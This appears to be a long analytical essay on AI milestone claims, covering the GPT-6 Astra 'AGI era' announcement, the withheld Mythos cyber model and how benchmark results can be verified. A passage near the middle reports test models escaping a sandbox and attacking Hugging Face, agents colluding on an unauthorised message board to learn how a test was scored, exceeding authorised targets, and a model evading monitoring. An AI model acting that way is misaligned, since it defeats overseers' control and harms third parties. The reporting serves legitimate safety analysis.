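No leading developer paused, but the letter attracted a great deal of attention. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and set up the body now called the AI Security Institute. The timing alone can't show how much of this was due to the letter, to "Sparks" or to the public's experience of ChatGPT.

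Some critics thought the letter was itself hype. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose work the organizers had cited, replied that it exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, gave reporters both a cautious and a confident version of his claim that AGI had arrived. In a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He ended with the line quoted in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

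Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the April 2026 agreement, a declaration would have gone to the expert panel. Afterwards, it had no contractual consequences for OpenAI, and Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

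Jensen Huang agreed with Brockman, but his company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) is more independent and partly sympathetic. It interprets Brockman's statement as a historical claim that people will someday see Astra as the start of an era, much as the first smartphone started one without having every feature of later models. On this reading, the claim could turn out to be right, but nobody can test it yet.

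Information Age also interviewed two critics. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that someone would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. Her objection is harder to answer because it would still apply if Astra passed every test Walsh could think of.

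Although known as a skeptic, Marcus (2026) responded positively to the model in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He considered Astra a real advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had long recommended. He did not accept success on games as proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to have problems with open-ended work in the real world.

OpenAI could have offered more relevant evidence from GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, which is close to the definition of AGI in its charter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials did not include GDPval. TNW reports that OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

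A narrower claim, about Astra's cybersecurity abilities, affected safety work more clearly than the talk of AGI did. OpenAI's preparedness framework, a written policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Fried writes that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after concluding that Astra might reach this level. It also blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in the versions it offered to customers. The evidence of a causal link is strong because OpenAI itself gave the threshold as the reason.

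### GPT-2 and the first model held back

OpenAI had delayed a model over safety concerns once before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs, but at first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers turned this into a story about an AI that was too dangerous to release.

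OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two computer science graduates of Brown University had built a model of the same size and put it online. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI presented its nine-month delay in fully releasing GPT-2 as an experiment, partly to practice for more capable models. Many people now remember the episode as a false alarm or a publicity stunt, and a commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* describes the delay as "a marketing strategy". The fear of large-scale harm from GPT-2 did turn out to be exaggerated, but the delay had little downside for the public. Later language models made convincing spam and propaganda cheap to produce, so the concern was reasonable, though early.

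It is unclear whether the publicity brought in money. Microsoft invested $1 billion five months after the announcement, but it also wanted a large customer for its cloud computers. The order of events is the only public evidence of a connection.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had made such a decision since GPT-2. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could repair their software first.

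Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks. Anthropic's previous leading model had produced two. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, compared this evidence to a "highlight reel". Contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but Anthropic had not revealed how often Mythos reported flaws in code that had none.

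The missing figure matters because most code is sound. Suppose that a tool checks 100,000 files, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. If it catches 90% of the flawed files and wrongly reports 1% of the others, it produces 90 real findings and 999 false ones. The share of its reports that are correct is:

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Someone who saw only the 90 real flaws would think the tool was excellent, while a programmer who had to check all 1,089 reports might find it barely usable.

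*Against Credulous AI Hype* objects that Anthropic tested Mythos on a copy of Firefox without some of its usual defenses, and that nearly all the successful attacks used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%.

The post also mentions that a security company, Aisle, found many of the same flaws with much smaller public models. Commenters replied that Aisle sells a competing approach, that it made the flaws much easier to find by giving its models the relevant pieces of code instead of making them search, and that it did not report a false alarm rate either.

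### Independent tests of Mythos

The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been running cyber tests on AI models since 2023. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

The institute also built simulated networks, because a real attacker has to combine many skills. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it. On average, Mythos completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds results for a newer version of Mythos from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*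 (Shah, 2026).

| Simulation | First version of Mythos, April | Newer version, May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | None | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 successes out of 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10, so the improvement on the first simulation could be luck. But even one success shows that the attack is possible, and an attacker can usually try again.

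The institute acknowledged that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small and poorly defended systems. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the results in Scientific American to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but he still thought Mythos was "a big deal".

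Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, saw no evidence yet that Mythos had significantly changed the threat, and suggested that it might be Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. The institute's results are hard to reconcile with that suggestion, because Mythos did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on a long task that Anthropic had not designed.

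The milder objection that Mythos only continued an existing trend also looks weaker than it did in April. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

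### How banks and governments responded

Banks and regulators reacted to Mythos within days. The Bank of England said that testing for AI risks had intensified after Mythos appeared, and German banks consulted the authorities. The institutions themselves named the model, which is good evidence that it prompted their reaction, but this doesn't show that they judged the danger correctly. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security officers and vendors have an incentive to stress the worst possible outcome even if they expect much less harm.

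The effect on US policy is less certain. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it directs agencies to speed up the use of AI in cyber defense, design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release powerful models, and prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted attacks. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the White House had opposed such measures but changed its position after the Mythos announcement.

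But officials had apparently started some of this work before Mythos came out. A source told Axios that a related plan for testing AI used by the government was already under way (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that concern about Mythos changed the administration's overall approach very little. The order explicitly rules out using its testing framework as the basis for mandatory licensing. Mythos therefore probably had more effect on when the government acted than on what it was willing to require.

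### The argument that warnings help AI companies

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warn of imminent AGI have made the problem worse. By describing language models as world-changing, he writes, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped them become rich, and convinced governments that they could not do without the technology. He suggests this may be partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous drones. OpenAI then signed a contract that Marcus considers weak.

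He adds that dramatic predictions distract people from existing harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that the public may stop listening before real AGI arrives. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which spent only seven pages of a 244-page document on the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

Marcus disagrees with short timelines and with people who repeat companies' claims without checking them, but he does not oppose safety work. He signed the pause letter, and he writes that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

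The publicity part of Marcus's argument is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI's founders were worried about advanced AI, and warnings about its power probably attracted talent and money. But customers also pay for products that work, and Marcus does not estimate how much smaller the companies would be without the warnings. His account of Hegseth's motives is a guess, as he signals with "perhaps".

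The claim that the warnings were false has become harder to defend. Marcus quotes a passage he wrote in summer 2025, when he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists in anything except menial work. AI systems have since solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. His other point applies even if the warnings were accurate, because a warning that AI will soon be very powerful also gives investors and generals a reason to want it. More careful forecasts would not remove that side effect.

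### Acting before there is proof

People who favor early action reply that proof may come too late to be useful. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may have no time to prepare. If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in the year it might take to pass a law:

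2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

A precaution can also be worth taking when the danger is unlikely. Suppose that it costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if the danger is real. The precaution then pays on average whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. If the probability is 10%, the average gain is:

0.10 × 50 − 1 = 4

In this example the warning is a false alarm nine times out of ten, and people should still act on it. A string of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the warnings were mistakes. The evidence needed for a precaution depends on how much it gives up. Delaying one model for a few months gives up little, but stopping all AI development would give up large benefits and would need much stronger evidence.

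By late 2026 there was also evidence of danger that did not depend on anyone's publicity. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

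OpenAI then designed a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test itself. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, which leaves more doubt about how Astra behaves outside the test.

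Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, a few weeks after announcing the "AGI era", OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. According to Reuters, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. A company has much less to gain from admitting that a model it wanted to sell failed its tests than from calling a model too powerful to release, which can bring publicity.

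These events show that developers had trouble controlling models they had already built, which is a reason for safety work that does not require trusting any forecast. None of them shows that a catastrophe is close or that AGI has arrived.

### Have false alarms lowered concern?

The calculation above leaves out lost trust. Suppose that each false alarm makes people ignore 20% of the next ten warnings, each of which would have been worth 4 units. With a 90% chance that the first warning is false, the expected cost is:

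0.90 × 10 × 4 × 0.20 = 7.2

This loss is more than the 4 units gained by acting on the first warning. If people ignore 20% of only one later warning, the loss is just 0.72 units. So whether early warnings do more harm than good can depend on how long people remember the failed ones.

Research on tornadoes shows that false alarms are dangerous in at least some settings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that more people died in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But people learn within hours whether a tornado warning was false, while a warning about AGI may have no date at which it clearly fails.

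Surveys do not show a general loss of concern about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year of "Sparks" and the pause letter, and was 50% in 2025. Among AI researchers, support for giving safety research more priority grew between 2016 and 2022, despite the premature claims of those years. These surveys cannot rule out that concern would have risen even further without the false alarms.

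Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Marcus's point about distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed news headlines to participants in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The participants saw the headlines only briefly, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hearing failed predictions for years.

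A loss of trust in particular companies might not show up in these figures either. Someone can stop believing anything Anthropic or OpenAI announces about its own models and still worry about AI. Pew would count that person as concerned, but the next company warning might not persuade them to act.

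## How milestone claims can be verified

People who distrust a company can still believe its claim if someone independent has checked it. The table lists eight checks in the order a checker would normally apply them, starting before the test.

| Check | Overclaim it can catch |
|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | The developer decides what counts as success after seeing the result |
| Held-out test items | The system has seen the answers, or the developer has prepared for these particular questions |
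| Disclosure of funding, access and test conditions | The result holds only with unusual computing power, many attempts or human help |
| A suitable human baseline | "Human level" means the level of hurried or unqualified people |
| An independent rerun on the released model | The result is false, or belongs to a version nobody can use |
| A measure of statistical uncertainty | The difference could easily be due to chance |
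| An audit of what the test measures | The result is real but does not show the ability in the headline |
| A public correction | People go on repeating a claim that has already failed |

### Criteria and hidden answers

If a developer states in advance what would count as success, it cannot switch to an easier test after seeing the results. Kapor and Kurzweil set the criteria for their bet this way, agreeing to published rules in 2002. But nobody published the test that would be used by the expert panel that was supposed to verify any OpenAI declaration of AGI.

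*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026), a project in which university mathematicians test AI on research problems, shows how hard it is to set criteria for grading research. In February 2026, the mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work, along with encrypted answers that had never been online, and released the answers about a week later. Until then, no AI system could look up the answers, and the mathematicians could not quietly change them after seeing what the systems produced. But the group had not decided how to grade the attempts. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt.

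OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. The company also disclosed that its staff had suggested strategies worth retrying, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training and solved more problems as the days passed, so the successes came from several versions. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show what one version would have solved alone.

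The second round of First Proof was stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. About 30 specialists then graded the anonymized solutions as they would referee journal articles. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without having the correction checked. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

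Secret test questions matter because models memorize so much of what is public. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden parts of MMLU questions 57% of the time, well above chance. The paper proposes running AI tests like supervised school exams, with secret questions that organizers retire after use. Before each exam, the organizers would publish a hash of the questions and answers. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders could later confirm that the organizers had not changed anything.

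Keeping questions secret is difficult when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. During First Proof's preliminary tests, Google kept the questions for at least three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. In the second round, the organizers ran preliminary tests only through services that promised not to store any data. This excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from the preliminary tests, although it was one of the systems they were about to grade.

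How organizers choose questions can also distort a trend. Suppose two models are equally good and each solves a random half of a large pool of problems. If the organizers keep only the problems that the first model missed, it will score 0% and the second will score about 50%. A forecaster would mistake this gap for a huge advance. Wohnig and colleagues make this objection to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers selected questions that particular models got wrong.

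### What developers should disclose

To verify a milestone claim, a reader needs to know who paid for the test, who could see the questions, which version of the model was tested, how much computing power it used and how many attempts it had. The public learned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to it only after the benchmark launched.

For mathematical discoveries, the number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also complained in his 2026 lecture that announcements often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with earlier work. In response, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems. Each model had the same software and a budget of $300 per problem, and had to supply a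 proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four solved none.

A low success rate can still be impressive if the developer states it openly. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. These figures show that the agent usually fails and that its successes are cheap. OpenAI's October 2026 release was less complete. It gave the approximate number of problems attempted, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders cannot judge how much the wording of the prompts helped with the other results.

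### Which people to compare with

The human baseline should match the claim, as the disputes over translation and the bar exam showed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 445 language model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft discuss and found that only 32.4% included any comparison with people.

First Proof has a kind of baseline that is easier to collect. Before the second round, the mathematicians who contributed problems recorded how hard they had found them. One geometry problem had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his time, and no AI system made substantial progress on it. Another problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken a team of three four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees. Two problems are limited evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that whatever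 takes people longer is harder for AI.

### Rerunning the test

Independent reruns are the best protection against false results, and against true results from models that nobody can use. ARC Prize (2025) runs a program for this, ARC Prize Verified, which has an academic panel and awards badges for confirmed scores. ARC Prize warns that scores reported by developers and other outsiders are often not comparable with its own, and that companies use scores to promote new products and even to raise money. When it tested the o3 released in April 2025, it found the model much weaker on its puzzles than the version OpenAI had announced.

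First Proof's third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that repeatedly calls Astra and other models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. The organizers deducted points for wrong answers to discourage bluffing.

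A rerun is much more useful when other people can repeat it. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) names the models behind each system and links to the prompts, code, logs and referee reports. But the answers are now public, so repeating the test would no longer give good evidence about newer models.

### Statistical uncertainty

Ten problems are too few for a precise score. The 95% Wilson interval is about 60% to 98% for nine out of ten, and 40% to 89% for seven out of ten. ProofCouncil may well be better than Astra alone, but this test can't show by how much.

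Most benchmarks leave out this kind of calculation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results, and most had results that were hard to replicate.

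Even a precise average can hide what happened on individual tasks. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 50 |
| Each of tasks 2 to 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 66 | 62 |

Model A has the higher average, but it loses four tasks out of five, and dropping the first task would reverse the ranking.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for this problem on ten public leaderboards, comparing up to 20 leading models on each. For every pair, Oh asked three questions about the model with the higher average:

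- Is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks?
- Does it win more than 60% of the tasks?
- Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the ranking?

Model A fails on all three, though only narrowly on the first. In the real data, the better model failed on at least one question in about 52% of the 1,702 pairs.

That figure covers ten leaderboards in fields as different as speech recognition and time series forecasting, where the failure rate reached 75%. On the two leaderboards for language models, it was 39% and 44%. Most of the pairs did not include the top model, so nobody was necessarily claiming that the winner was the world's best. However, on the MMLU leaderboard the problem was worst among the top ten models, which are the ones companies advertise.

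This gives forecasters more reason to doubt claims that one leading model has narrowly beaten another than claims of rapid progress. A rise from 8% to 63% on the same benchmark would be much more likely to hold up under any of these tests than a half-point lead.

### What the test measures

After confirming a score, a checker still has to determine whether it demonstrates the ability claimed in the headline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two requirements borrowed from psychology. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others. Discriminant validity means that the scores can be distinguished from scores for other abilities. If a mathematics test ranked models in the same order as a spelling test, it might only be measuring model size.

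Readers can also check a claim by reading the test questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. They also judge GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning in general.

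These percentages are approximate, because two people who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately. The review covered benchmarks from leading academic conferences, so it missed many that companies published themselves.

Verifying a benchmark score also requires checking the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three companies. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer, and on 61 the models' shared answer was right. Checking questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key is therefore an efficient way to find errors. The 63 questions are about 1.2% of the total, while the top two models on Oh's MMLU leaderboard were only 0.07 percentage points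 apart.

First Proof's referees found problems that a pass mark alone would not have shown. In the second round, three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related case. One solution followed his paper almost line by line in places, including its terminology and the letters it used as labels, without citing it. The proofs were correct, so they show that AI can adapt an argument to a new setting, but they are weaker evidence that it could have found the argument itself. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

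### Correcting the record

A correction should state the original claim, what has changed and why, and it should appear wherever the claim did. OpenAI did this fairly well after the first round of First Proof. It had initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, then wrote publicly that it now believed the proof was wrong. Deleting a post, as Kevin Weil did with his claim about the Erdős problems, stops some people from repeating the claim but doesn't tell those who have already read it that it was wrong.

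### An invented example

Suppose a developer announces a model that solves 75 of 300 hard problems, or 25%, when the best earlier model solved 2%. The developer holds both the problems and the answers. An outside group then gives the released model 50 similar problems that the developer has never seen, and it solves 5, or 10%.

The 95% Wilson intervals are about 20% to 30% for the developer's result and 4% to 21% for the outside group's. They overlap slightly, but the results probably conflict, because a model with a true success rate of 25% on the outside group's problems would get 5 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. The interval for the difference between the two rates is about 3 to 23 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

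The developer may say that its model solved 25% of the developer's own problems, if it also gives the model version, the computing power and the number of attempts. It should not claim that the model can solve 25% of such problems in general. The outside group may say that the released model solved 10% of new problems and that the higher score does not seem to carry over to them, but it has no grounds yet for accusing the developer of cheating. Nobody should combine the results into 80 out of 350, or 23%, because most of those problems come from the developer's set, which is the one in doubt.

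To find the cause, the outside group could ask to run the released model on the developer's 300 problems as well.

| What the outside group finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model scores about 10% on the developer's problems too | The developer used another version, more computing power or more attempts |
| It scores about 25% on them, and specialists who don't know where each problem came from rate the outside group's as harder | The two sets differ in difficulty |
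| It scores about 25% on them, and the specialists rate both sets as equally hard | The model had seen the problems, or the developer had trained it on very similar ones |

Now consider a forecaster who wants to know whether any model will solve half of such problems within two years. Before the announcement, the forecaster puts the chance at 20%. It would be 60% if the new model's true rate on unseen problems is 25%, and 35% if the rate is 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that these are the only two possibilities and that the forecaster at first gives the developer's figure a 70% chance of being right. After the announcement, the forecast is:

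0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 35% = 52.5%

A model with a true rate of 25% gets exactly 5 out of 50 right about 0.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% does so about 18.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the outside test therefore lowers the probability of the 25% rate from 70% to:

(0.70 × 0.005) / (0.70 × 0.005 + 0.30 × 0.185) ≈ 6%

The forecast becomes:

0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 35% = 36.5%

The forecaster should give up about half of the increase. There has clearly been progress, because a model no better than its predecessor, with a true rate of 2%, would get 5 or more out of 50 right only about 0.3% of the time. Returning to 20%, as if the claim had been debunked, would be about as large a mistake as staying at 52.5%.

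The forecast could rise again if the cause turned out to be computing power, because expensive abilities often become cheap. Between June and October 2026, the cost of running OpenAI's entry in First Proof fell from $117 to $36, while the entry solved two more problems.

### What checking costs

Verification can take months. First Proof began choosing problems for its second round in March 2026, needed 30 referees to grade ten problems, and published the results on June 10. News of a product launch spreads within hours, so most people will have formed an opinion before any careful check is finished.

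Wohnig and colleagues want test questions kept secret, but they admit that private benchmarks give a great deal of power to whoever runs them, since outsiders can't inspect the questions or the scoring. First Proof avoids this by publishing everything after each round, but it then needs new problems, and its organizers estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable ones a year.

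Evaluators also need money, and may get it from the companies whose systems they test. The first round of First Proof had no funding. For the second, the organizers asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. They spent the donations on creating problems and grading solutions, and paid none to the editorial board. Anonymous grading also makes it hard for referees to favor a donor. But the organizers still decide which systems to accept, and might hesitate to offend a donor.

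Some answers are becoming too hard for people to grade. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as correct unless another AI model can point to a specific error in it and a judge confirms the error. People who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the last. The researchers tested the method on mathematics with eight models and got stable rankings that agreed well with other tests. However, a wrong answer may still pass if no critic is good enough to find the mistake. In mathematics, a Lean proof is stronger evidence, provided someone has checked that the formal statement is the intended one.

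### Evaluators inside the companies

These methods don't help with models that only their developers can use. First Proof accepts only systems built on publicly available models, so it could not have tested the internal models behind the largest mathematical results of 2026. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work inside the companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes fixed-scope agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential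 information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners also have legal powers. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, which gives an evaluator who hopes to keep such access a reason to be tactful.

These arrangements are still a clear improvement on a company's own word. An evaluator inside the company can see failed attempts, earlier versions and internal disagreements that never appear in an announcement. Readers should check whether the evaluator discloses any redactions and states whether they change the conclusions, as METR did in its report on the pace of research at Anthropic. They should also check the agreed scope, because an evaluator who examined only one kind of risk cannot vouch for the company's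 other claims about the model.

### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters can't run most of these checks themselves, but they can track who has. The following habits make it easier to learn from a claim and to undo the effect of a bad one.

- Write down a forecast before a major launch or test result, and another one after it. People who rely on memory tend to think they expected whatever happened.
- Next to the second forecast, note which checks somebody has completed and which are still missing.
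- Update on an unchecked claim immediately, but by less than on a checked one. Waiting for every check to finish means ignoring many claims that are probably true.
- Decide in advance when to look for corrections, such as after one month and after six. Corrections usually get less coverage than the original news.
- When a correction arrives, go back to the forecast from before the claim and work forward again with the corrected facts. This is safer than shaving a little off the current number.
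- Examine a correction as carefully as the claim itself, remembering the dispute over the Connes conjecture.

A log like this also lets a forecaster estimate how often announcements hold up instead of guessing. Suppose 14 of the 20 claims recorded over two years have held up. The 95% interval for the share that hold up is then about 48% to 85%, which is wide but much better than an impression formed from the most famous failures. The forecaster should keep separate counts for different kinds of claim, because some kinds fail more often than others.
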